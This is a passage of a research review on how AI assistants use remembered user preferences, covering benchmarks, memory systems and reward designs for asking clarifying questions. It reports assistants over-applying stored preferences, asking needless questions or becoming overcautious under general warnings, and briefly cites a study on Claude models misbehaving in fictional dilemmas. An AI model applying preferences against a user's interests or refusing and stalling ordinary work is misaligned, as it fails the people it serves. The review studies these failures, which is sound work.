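Written answers suited both situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. Models usually failed by using the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing replies but among the weakest at writing them. Choosing and writing are scored by different rules, so the drop between the columns doesn't show exactly how much harder writing is.

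### What forgetting explains

Forgetting rarely explains why models over-apply a preference. When Yoon and colleagues asked their ten models to list the user's preferences, every model recalled all of them. Lu and colleagues put the preference in the prompt in both situations, along with 15 other memories. Neither cutting the list from 16 memories to five nor moving it to another part of the prompt consistently helped models choose the right reply. These results rule out a lost preference as the cause and make the length of the list an unlikely one.

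Losing the circumstances is a more serious problem, and it depends on the memory system. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues on applying preferences to other people or tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 79% of the time when it saw the whole conversation, but only 28% of the time when it saw just what Mem0, a widely used memory system, had stored and retrieved. Over-application rose only from 17% to 21%, so most of the new errors were of another kind. In the committee case, the user ends by asking only what the assistant would recommend "for the situation we discussed". An assistant that remembers the user's decision style but has lost the venue and the committee can't answer that, which may account for many of these errors. With A-Mem, which passes the model nearly five times as much text as Mem0, the model answered correctly 83% of the time.

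### Recognising the context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out which preference belongs to which context. In its example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr Chen and on computational methods with Dr Park. Each of the 756 test cases has eight earlier conversations, in which the user reveals preferences through feedback on the assistant's drafts, followed by a new request. The model has to predict what the user will want for the new request.

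Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. About 49% of the preferences it inferred were correct, and it found 65% of those it should have. When the researchers showed it only the earlier conversations that matched the new request's context, those figures rose to 70% and 85%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant conversations, though the model still misread some preferences when it had only those. Following a preference was easier than inferring it. When the researchers gave the model the correct preference, its responses scored 9.6 out of 10 for satisfying it, compared with 7.2 when it had to infer the preference.

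Most models did worse when the history also contained an opposite preference from another context. They did better when the relevant conversation was recent, which suggests that they partly relied on recency. Relying on recency would mislead a travel assistant booking a work trip if the user planned a holiday last week and hasn't flown for work since spring. In a sample of poor answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86% had taken the preference from the wrong context.

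Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer ones that Lu and colleagues tested seem better at recognising when a preference fits, at least when they could choose a reply from a list. Seven of the eight picked the reply that followed the preference in 71% to 79% of the situations where it fitted, and in only 12% to 23% of those where it didn't. The difference almost vanished when five models were tested without being shown the situation, so they must have been using the situation to choose.

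But when the researchers removed the memories and kept the situation, more than half of the difference remained. A model can tell that mild soup suits someone with hiccups without knowing anything about the user's tastes. So high scores for choosing from a list are weaker evidence of good judgment about preferences than they appear.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues shows why checking whether a memory is relevant doesn't prevent over-application. A classifier that read the preference, the request and the situation judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. In a separate decision, it decided to apply the preference in 88% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25% of those where it didn't. "Always book the cheapest flight" is relevant to every flight the user takes, so a system that retrieves relevant memories will retrieve it for the 9 a.m. meeting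 too.

### Acting on what was recognised

Models often write unsuitable replies even when they can choose suitable ones. Lu and colleagues could score Claude Opus 5's written answers for 719 of the pairs in which it had chosen suitable replies to both situations. In 641 of them (89%), it used the preference in both written answers. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 72% to 92%. Failure to recognise the context can't easily explain these cases, although some of the choices may have been right for reasons unrelated to the preference.

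One pair of situations involves a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market hall counter. In the first, the user's wristband has plenty of credit. Claude Opus 5 chose the listed reply that recommended a pour-over coffee, and its own answer recommended one too. In the second, the wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. The model chose the listed reply that recommended house drip coffee, but its own answer advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on something like a regional pastry, then walking 35 to 40 minutes to a shop that makes coffee by hand.

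The scoring model marked this as a failure, and the answer has a clear fault, because the user may not be able to afford the pastry. But it isn't obvious that the assistant should have set the preference aside. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer no coffee to coffee from an urn. The assistant might have done better to ask, "Your credit only covers the urn. Is that all right, or would you rather wait?" than to order the coffee or reject it.

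Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found a similar gap with memories that later events had made obsolete. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a user says something that undermines an earlier statement without mentioning it. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. Some of the changes concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others are knock-on effects, like the effect of the broken leg on cycling. The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with these results:

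| Type of question | Example | Correct when the same fact changed | Correct for knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old information | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old information for granted | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Leaves the old information out | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

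Its overall score was 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 15.7%. The last row is the closest to ordinary use, because people seldom ask an assistant whether its memories are out of date. The middle row is harder to interpret, because if a user says today that they cycle every day, that may be better evidence than an injury they mentioned some time ago. An assistant that accepted the newer statement wouldn't always be wrong.

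Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system they ran with the older model GPT-4o mini. When users made requests that didn't mention the old information, the system retrieved the new information 68% of the time, but even when it did, 79% of the answers failed. LightMem usually kept both the old and new memories without marking either as out of date.

The researchers also built a system that decides which old memories to retire when new information arrives. With the same GPT-4o mini model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that were about the old information or assumed it was still true. On requests that didn't mention the old information, the system scored 32% when the same fact had changed and 43% when a change to one fact affected another, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correct record helps an assistant answer questions about the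 past, but the assistant also has to use that record in tasks such as planning the commute.

### Why a model might keep using the preference

Lu and colleagues offer several explanations but have not tested them. One is that a list of replies includes the option of setting the preference aside, which a model writing its own answer would have to generate itself. The model may also treat the preference as a requirement and use its reasoning to find a way to meet it, as with the long walk for coffee.

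Yoon and colleagues found examples of models reasoning in this way. In one, a model listed a newsletter format, a sarcastic tone, the voice of a primary school teacher and the nickname "Joker" as requirements, and ticked them off. In a better case, a model preparing a letter for an immigration interview checked whether each of a similar set of preferences was appropriate and dropped the ones that weren't. The researchers suggest that training rewards models for following preferences and rarely teaches them when not to apply one. This fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where models were good at satisfying a preference once they had it. But the explanation remains a guess, because neither study varied the training.

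A simpler explanation for some of the misapplied preferences is the prompt. Yoon and colleagues' ordinary prompt says that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction to use them. Adding two sentences that asked the model to include suitable preferences and suppress unsuitable ones cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86% to 13%. The model could therefore usually identify unsuitable preferences, such as jokes for a loan officer, but usually didn't filter them out unless asked.

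The same explanation doesn't work for the answers that Lu and colleagues collected, because their ordinary prompt already told models to use memories when relevant and not to force them in. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two suitable answers only from 18% to 27%. With the stricter prompt, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both answers slightly more often. Instructions helped much more with formal letters, probably because models know the conventions of those letters well, while a hiccuping companion is only a hint.

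General warnings can also make an assistant too cautious. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only when relevant and appropriate. With the whole conversation available, its accuracy rose from 79% to 83% in cases where a preference might not extend to other people or tasks, but fell from 60% to 43% in cases that called for a personalised answer. Asking the model "Are you sure?" after it had answered reduced accuracy in both kinds of case, to 43% in the first and 15% in the second.

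Reasoning can help a model apply preferences where they fit if the prompt asks it to be selective. Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without explicit reasoning. With the ordinary prompt, reasoning increased both appropriate and inappropriate use of preferences. When they asked one of these models, Qwen3 235B, to be selective, the reasoning version applied more preferences appropriately and misapplied fewer than the version without reasoning.

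### How far to trust the tests

Rates of over-application vary widely between tests, partly because researchers count it differently. Xiang and colleagues count it only when the preference controls part of a decision that it shouldn't, so an assistant may mention the preference or make some allowance for it. Lu and colleagues count even implicit reliance on the preference as use. An assistant that recommended mild soup with chilli oil on the side could pass under Xiang's rule but fail under Lu's. The range from 14% to over 90% therefore doesn't show how often an assistant would annoy a real user.

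*BenchPreS* leaves out the hardest decisions, which makes its labels more reliable. Three of the researchers behind it labelled the preferences independently, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. They also dropped contexts where the answer depends on a relationship, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. This makes the failures harder to dispute, since all three labellers agreed that the jokes didn't belong in a loan application. But the results are little guide to doubtful cases, where an assistant might need to ask.

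Some labels in the other tests are less certain. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. Under the test's label, the assistant should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could just as well be on a long trip to Arizona, and a sensible assistant would check before changing their home address.

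Language models wrote much of the material and did most of the scoring. In *BenchPreS*, the scoring model agreed with a person on 89% of 300 sampled judgments, enough to distinguish a rate of 41% from one of 86%. Lu and colleagues had no such check for their written answers, which were all scored by DeepSeek V4 Flash. If it sometimes counted an explanation for ignoring the preference as following it, the assistants would appear to perform worse than they did.

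Two people reviewed 200 of the pairs, but only after the researchers had revised one or both situations in 107 of them. The models had taken the test with the original versions. Both reviewers agreed with the intended labels in 180 pairs, including all 93 that the researchers hadn't changed. Each situation came with four possible replies. In the 200 situations where the reply that followed the preference was supposed to be right, both reviewers accepted it only 157 times. Some of the models' wrong choices may therefore reflect poor options.

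Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which an answer offered both a preference-based option and an ordinary one without choosing between them. Excluding these and unusable outputs removed 6% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. This doesn't explain the poor results, because no model would reach 30% even if every excluded pair counted as a success. But it means the test leaves out answers that offer both options, whether or not they suit the situation. If the user has already said that someone is sharing the bowl, "spicy if you're alone, mild if you're sharing" ignores that information. If the circumstances leave the matter open, as with the coffee, offering both options may be the most helpful reply. Some other tests give credit for asking the user, but neither this one nor *BenchPreS* does.

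All the users in these tests are invented, so the labels record only what other people or models thought those users ought to want. A real user who always wants the cheapest flight might be glad or furious if the assistant kept to that preference for a trip with two tired parents. Developers have also released newer models since these experiments, and those models' rates may be different.

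## How can an assistant be trained to judge this?

Training a model to make this judgment requires a standard for its behavior and a reward for meeting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their standards, which give some guidance on inferring what people want but leave much of the flight problem unresolved.

### What the written rules ask for

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions to exercise "good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

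On this approach, a stored preference is evidence of what the user wants. "Always book the cheapest flight" is good evidence that the user cares about price, but weaker evidence of what they want on work trips. The 9 a.m. meeting in the calendar is also evidence. This approach doesn't settle how much evidence the assistant needs before it buys a ticket.

In an earlier version, which was more definite about asking, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding was an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Under this rule, the assistant booking the flight can compare fares without asking, because only paying for the 8.10 arrival depends on what "always" meant. The words "as appropriate" leave open whether a £70 difference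 is enough reason to ask.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is a long document about Claude's values and behaviour that describes its own role in training as crucial. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Booking the 8.10 arrival because the user once said "always" would be too literal, while booking the evening flight, a good hotel and a taxi because the meeting sounds important would be too liberal. Ruling out these extremes still leaves the assistant free to book the evening flight alone, find an earlier one that morning, or ask.

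Worked examples could fill these gaps if they were hard enough. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For example, a model could give the right answer every time about a flight that lands after the meeting has started without having learned what to do about the 8.10.

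Writing a rule down also doesn't make a model follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Why ordinary preference training discourages questions

In ordinary preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters see the conversation so far but not what would happen next. They may therefore prefer a reply that gives a flight number, a price and a baggage allowance to one that asks whether the user wants the cheapest flight again or one the evening before, because the question seems to leave the user with more to do.

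Suppose 60% of the people who make this request want the flight that arrives at 8.10 and 40% want the evening flight. Raters compare a reply that books the 8.10 with one that asks which flight to book, and each rater imagines being the user. Those who would want the 8.10 prefer the booking. Even if all the others prefer the question, the booking wins by six votes to four. Training on such votes pushes the model towards booking the 8.10 every time, which gives four in ten users the wrong flight.

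Zhang, Knox and Choi, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), changed what the comparison measures. They simulated the turns that would follow each reply and preferred the reply that led to the better outcome. In the flight example, booking the 8.10 satisfies 60% of users, so it scores 0.6. A question lets the assistant satisfy everyone, and if being asked costs the user 0.1, it scores 0.9. Now the question wins. If 95% of users want the 8.10, booking it scores 0.95 and the question loses, so the same method can teach a model when to keep quiet. This is the value-of-information comparison again, made during training. (REVOIR makes it at the moment of the request and needs no training.)

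The labels in this method record which reply was better but not by how much, so a question that saves someone from buying a useless £300 ticket counts the same as one that was barely worth asking.

Other researchers had already judged the early part of a conversation by how it ended. In STaR-GATE (2024), a model practises asking questions and then trains on the conversations that turned out well. That rewards every question in a successful conversation, including any that contributed nothing. CollabLLM (2025) scores a reply by its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. Two methods from 2026 score each question separately.

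### CIGAsk

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained small models to answer questions that are sometimes ambiguous. Most of their results come from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text in which 16% of the questions are ambiguous. One ambiguous question asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. The model can think, ask the user up to three questions, or answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user. It is given the intended year but mentions it only if the model asks about it.

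The system is called CIGAsk, after "counterfactual information gain". Its reward for one attempt has three parts:

reward = F + 0.3 × (sum of IG over the questions asked) + bonus

*F* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one. IG is the information gain from a single question:

IG = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, given the same conversation with the reply removed)

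A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct figure a 20% chance without the reply and 80% with it. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. In the researchers' example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the user merely repeated the question. A reply like that leaves the probability about where it was, so it earns almost nothing. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the right figure. (The researchers limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2, so that one question can't dominate the reward.)

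The bonus covers whether the model should have asked at all:

| | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The model makes five attempts at each request, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. These are the results on 1,952 PACIFIC questions, all with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen2.5:

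| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses for itself | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
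| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Prompting alone didn't work, since the untrained model asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. Rewarding only the final answer produced almost no questions, even though asking would often have led to a better answer. The model rarely asked questions when this stage of training began, so it had little chance to learn that asking helps. The bonus gets it to ask, and the information gain teaches it to ask about the right thing.

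The last column matters more than it may seem to, because most requests are clear. In 1,000 requests with PACIFIC's mixture, CIGAsk would ask a question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous requests and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. By the benchmark's labels, three in five of its questions would be needless. When the same method was applied to Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model asked a question on about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so roughly one in six of its questions would be needless. Its answer score was almost as good (0.774). The reward alone evidently doesn't determine the rate of needless questions, but each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

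### Information gain in customer service

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward for AI agents that take actions. They modified τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to serve simulated shop and airline customers, so that the customer's first message is vague. After each action the agent takes, a separate small model, the clarifier, reads the conversation and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

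The reward for a question is the change in how probable the customer's true goal looks:

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)]

*L*, the length of the written goal, keeps long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. The assistant gets a reward of zero for staying silent and can get a negative reward for a needless question, because irrelevant talk can make the goal look less probable. This method therefore needs no separate bonus for knowing when to ask.

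The simulated customer used in training was designed to reveal information only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had volunteered everything in response to any question, the clarifier would have learned that any question was good enough.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on shop conversations and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the success rates when the agent was Qwen3-8B:

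| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a model's ratings of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent has the full request | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The gains are small. On the shop tasks, 1.8 percentage points is about two tasks out of 115. The gains could hardly have been larger, because this agent failed more than four tasks in five even when it had full information about what the customer wanted (last row). Across five agents, most of them stronger, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task.

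DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most of any agent, with its average success rate rising from 33.3% to 39.7%. With a larger, untrained clarifier, the same agent reached 39.6%, but that clarifier asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7. For this agent, the trained clarifier was useful because it got about the same results as the larger one while asking the customer fewer questions.

The two methods differ in which model estimates the probabilities. Deng and colleagues let the clarifier estimate them as it learned, and its reward rose steadily. Li and colleagues used a frozen copy. When they had the model being trained make the estimates instead, the answer score dropped from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. The tasks and models are too different to say which result would hold for a travel assistant, but a frozen copy seems the safer choice.

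In both experiments, the user knew the missing information but hadn't yet said it, so neither involved a remembered preference. Both methods can also reward a question whose answer wouldn't change the decision, such as whether the user wants an aisle seat when only middle seats are left.

### Too many questions or too few

The numbers in a reward determine how often a model asks, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. If *q* is the chance that a request is ambiguous, then under the CIGAsk bonus alone, asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average and not asking earns −0.3*q*. Asking therefore earns more whenever *q* is above one third. This encourages the model to ask even about some requests that are probably clear, which may partly explain the needless questions.

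If a missed question costs *A* and a needless one costs *B*, compared with doing the right thing, the model should ask when

*q* > B / (A + B).

In CIGAsk, *A* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.3. If *A* were nine times *B*, the threshold would be 10%, and if the two were equal it would be 50%. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the threshold, but it does change how much the bonus counts relative to the other parts of the reward. The model asked about fewer ambiguous requests when Li and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 (79%) and also when they lowered it to 0.1 (68%), so designers can't rely on a larger bonus to get more questions.

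The bonus is also the same for every ambiguous request, whatever the stakes. For a travel assistant, *A* should rise with the loss from a wrong booking.

The simulated user also affects how often a model asks. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model in this role, its answers matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked by hand. The model trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. Asking less makes sense with such a user, but not with one who answers properly. The opposite mistake, simulating a user who is always patient, attentive and right, is probably more common. It teaches a model that questions barely burden the user and always work, but in one of the studies of real people described earlier, between 12% and 17% of answers were wrong.

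Training can also go wrong if it rewards questions for looking good. In the table above, the clarifier trained on ratings of question quality matched the best result on shop tasks, but on airline tasks it did worse than using no clarifier.

Extra questions can lower an assistant's success rate even when nobody minds answering them. Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions allowed per task. The average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that the extra conversation distracts the agent from the task.

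### Building the memory to help

No reward can teach a model to respect the limits of a preference if the memory system has already discarded them. A useful record of the flight preference would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preference | "Always book the cheapest flight" |
| Source | The user, in chat, said once |
| Date | May 2026 |
| Occasion | Planning a summer holiday on a tight budget |
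| Scope | Holidays; work trips never came up |
| Status | Active, not confirmed since |

In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write records much like these, each with a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. The model reads the user's history and the current request, then writes a short list for a separate assistant that never sees the history. One record limits an order for oat milk to "this delivery only". Another marks a liking for spicy food as retracted and cites the message in which the user withdrew it.

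With these records, an assistant running on a large Qwen model correctly answered 53.7% of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users' preferences, compared with 48.9% for the best of five other memory systems. The assistant scored 56.9% when given the original history instead, but that history was about sixty times as long as the records. On 771 simulated delivery, restaurant and travel tasks, the assistant's average score with the records was 0.329, compared with 0.314 for the best rival.

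The labels account for only a small part of this. Training the same system to write plain sentences, without labels for evidence, scope or status, lowered accuracy on the questions by 1.3 points with one assistant and 1.9 with another. Hiding the current request from the writer lowered accuracy far more, to about 40% with the Qwen assistant, because the writer can't select the relevant details without the request.

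The labels helped most where a preference depended on circumstances. In small tests, Lu and colleagues gave the system preferences that held only when the user was with a partner, then asked for a recommendation for the user alone. The Qwen assistant was right in all ten cases when the records included scope, and in seven when it had plain sentences instead. A DeepSeek assistant with the same full records was right in only two. In the tests of retractions, the system correctly recorded in all ten cases that the user had withdrawn a preference, but the Qwen assistant gave the expected answer in only one case and the DeepSeek assistant in two. As in the coffee example from *PairPref*, the assistants had the information they needed but still used the preference.

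In 18,529 of the training examples, the researchers inserted a record of the preference that mattered for the request and, oddly, set its scope to "always" every time. The writer can evidently still record narrower scopes, but these examples are poor training for a system whose users will sometimes say "always" when they don't mean it.

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains the step between having a record and using it. The system stores each fact with its source and time and never overwrites it. Links between facts show that one has replaced another, or that two are in unresolved conflict. When a request arrives, a second model writes a note explaining which facts apply, what role each should play and which should take priority.

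The reward for a note is the score of the assistant's answer with the note minus the score of its answer without the note. The assistant has the same facts both times, so the reward is positive only if the note helps it use them better.

On *MemSyco-Bench*, the test with the tired parents and the painful knee, an assistant running on Qwen3-8B was right 57.6% of the time with this system, compared with 45.4% for the best of nine others. It wrongly relied on memories less often than with any other system (38%, against 48% for the next best), and it also did better when it was supposed to personalise its answer. General warnings about memory had improved one of these but made the other worse.

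Telling a model to think about which memories apply barely helped until it had learned from the results. The score was 49.6% without any note and 49.7% with notes the same model wrote before training.

Several of the same researchers built *MemSyco-Bench*, so it may favor their method, and the assistants tested were small or fairly old models. When Xiang and colleagues added the notes to six other memory systems, average scores on three benchmarks rose by between 0.2 and 4.9 points. This gain is more modest, but it suggests that the notes' benefit doesn't depend entirely on the system's own records.

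Neither system learns when to ask the user. In the delivery and travel tasks, Lu and colleagues even told the assistant to complete purchases and not to ask for anything already in its memory. The assistant could easily base a question on the systems' records, though. It can see what it doesn't know from a scope field that records that work trips never came up, or from a link that marks two facts as conflicting.

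### A possible training set

A training set for remembered preferences could combine the pieces above. Nobody has tested the proposal below in this form.

Each group of cases would share one stored preference and one request, such as "Please sort out my flight to Porto." Only the circumstances would change, so a model couldn't succeed by reacting to particular words in the request.

| Circumstances | Best action |
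|---|---|
| A second holiday, which the user is paying for | Book the cheapest flight |
| A 9 a.m. meeting; the user said last month that they always arrive the night before | Book the evening flight |
| A 9 a.m. meeting, with nothing on record about work trips | Ask |
| The same meeting, but the ticket is refundable and the user is reading the messages | Book a flight, say why, and offer the other |

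The last two cases involve the same doubt and differ only in the stakes. Without such pairs, a model could learn to ask whenever it is unsure. Another useful variation would shorten the full record to "prefers cheap travel". An assistant that would rightly have booked the cheapest flight for the second holiday may then need to ask first, because the shorter record doesn't show that the preference came from a holiday.

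The answers used in training should come from people who have given an assistant the preference, because a panel of judges could agree on one answer where those people would be split. For example, researchers could find a hundred people who have told an assistant to book the cheapest flight. If 95 of them want the cheapest flight for a second holiday too, the assistant should learn to apply the preference then. If they split evenly on whether they want the cheapest flight to a 9 a.m. meeting, it should learn to ask.

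The reward could then follow the earlier rule directly: *G* for the right booking, −*L* for the wrong one, and −*c* for each question. With the invented values used before (*G* = 10, *L* = 5 and *c* = 1), the average rewards are:

| Share of people who want the cheapest flight | Book it | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.25 | 9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 9 |
| 95%, but a mistake costs 90 | 5 | 9 |

This method needs no labels for which requests are ambiguous, and it takes the stakes into account. But the simulated user's wishes have to vary between attempts. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the same case, and the simulated user wants the cheapest flight in all five. Guessing "cheapest" always scores 10 and asking always scores 9, so the model learns to guess from that case. Drawing a new wish for each attempt, in the proportions found among real people, makes guessing as risky in training as it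 would be in use.

A model that has hardly ever asked would probably still need a bonus for asking at first, as in CIGAsk. Training on equal numbers of cases where it should apply the preference and cases where it should ask would stop it from doing well by always doing the same thing, but would also teach it to expect doubt far more often than it occurs. The final stage of training should therefore use a realistic mixture, in which most requests are easy.

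### Whether the training would carry over

A company can't write cases for every preference people have, so a model trained on flights and hotels also has to handle birthday presents and emails to a landlord. The clarification experiments give limited evidence on whether it can. The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained on shop tasks also helped with airline tasks, but both are customer service. Li and colleagues tried CIGAsk on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on only 6% of one set and 9% of the other, and some of its requests were sensible, such as asking which year was meant in "who won oscar for best director this month". These results are better evidence that it asks rarely than that it asks when it should, because the questions had no labels to show which of them needed clarifying.

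Research on a different kind of behaviour suggests that it may help to teach an assistant the reasons for behaving as it should. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) tested how older Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a rather different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which Anthropic says explains the reasons for the values it sets out.

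The equivalent for remembered preferences might be to train a model to advise a new human secretary. For example, the secretary's boss once said to book the cheapest flight, but now has a 9 a.m. meeting. The model has to explain whether the secretary should book, check or ask, and why. The explanation would mention that the boss was talking about a holiday, that the airport is fifty minutes from the meeting and that the ticket can't be refunded. Unlike a rule such as "ask about work flights", the same considerations also apply to a catering order or a delivery.

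The comparison is weak in one respect. Kutasov and colleagues used dilemmas where the aim was to make the model misbehave less, so a lesson that made it more careful in general would have looked like success. But an assistant that becomes more careful in general will ask whether price matters an hour after the user said it did. The explanations would also need to give the reasons not to ask: that the user has already answered, that a wrong guess would be easy to fix, or that someone who says "just sort out the trip" doesn't want to think about flights.

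## How should the choice between applying and asking be tested?

A test should include both cases that call for a question and cases that don't. Otherwise, an assistant could get full marks by always asking or by never asking. *BenchPreS* and *PairPref* give no credit for asking, so they can't show whether an assistant asks at the right times. Two other benchmarks from 2026 can, at least in part. One covers single decisions about something a user said earlier, and the other follows simulated users for four months.

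### Four possible actions

In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng present the Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark. Each item contains something a user said, a note that an assistant might store from it, and a later situation where the note might matter. The model chooses one of four actions:

| Action | When it is right | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist (store the note for good) | The user stated a lasting preference, or the note is a stable fact or an authorised rule | "I always prefer dark mode", when setting up a new workspace | 18 |
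| Ephemeral (treat it as temporary) | The note covers only one document, session or period | "Use APA for this report", when preparing an unrelated report | 22 |
| Verify (check a source) | A fact about the world may have changed, or rests on one unreliable signal | A restaurant was open one evening, and the user wants to rely on that next month | 18 |
| Clarify (ask the user) | It is unclear what the user meant or how far it reaches, two statements conflict, or the preference came second-hand | "Make it like last time", when several documents fit | 12 |

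The labelling rules also cover preferences whose stated period has ended. The model should ask if a mistake would matter, and otherwise treat the preference as temporary. When it is unsure whether to store a note permanently, it should choose a weaker commitment. That rule assumes that a wrong lasting memory does more harm than an unnecessary question, but the researchers say they measured neither harm.

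Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly on 81% of the 70 items when it had to name an action, but on only 53% when it had to select a software tool to carry the action out. Judging by its precision and recall scores, it chose to ask seven times when naming actions and was right six times. When selecting tools, it chose to ask twenty times and was right only six times. Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, never asked when selecting tools, and chose to store 41 of the 70 notes permanently. The two sets of instructions also differed in wording and in the role they gave the model, so the switch to tools may not have caused all of these differences.

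High scores on this benchmark may partly reflect how the researchers wrote it. The items fall into seven types, such as stable preferences and one-off corrections. Someone who knew only an item's type, and always gave the most common answer for that type, would score 80%, about the same as Claude. Asking is the right answer for twelve items, and eight of those are of one type, "ambiguous update". It is the right answer for only four of the twenty items about stable or passing preferences.

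Two people who hadn't written the items labelled them separately and agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.92 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Two others labelled cases built from real ChatGPT conversations and agreed on only 74%, with a kappa of 0.60. A third person settled the disagreements, which left 36 cases, only two of which called for a question. The small models tested on these cases missed both, but two cases are too few to establish much. They also don't show how often real requests call for a question, because the researchers gave every conversation the same invented sequel, set 30 days later.

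### Learning when a user wants to be asked

People also have preferences about being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can learn them. Its benchmark, MemPABench, covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should help, each with one setting for work and one for personal life. One preference is about which actions need approval, and another is about whether the assistant should guess missing details, ask for them all at once or ask for them one at a time.

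A language model simulates four users, whose personalities and preferences come from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed. Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four months of story time. The users reveal their preferences by reacting to what the assistant does, rather than by announcing them. For example, after the assistant sends a text without asking, one user tells it to check before contacting other people. In five of the sessions, the assistant's behaviour causes a problem and the user changes one preference.

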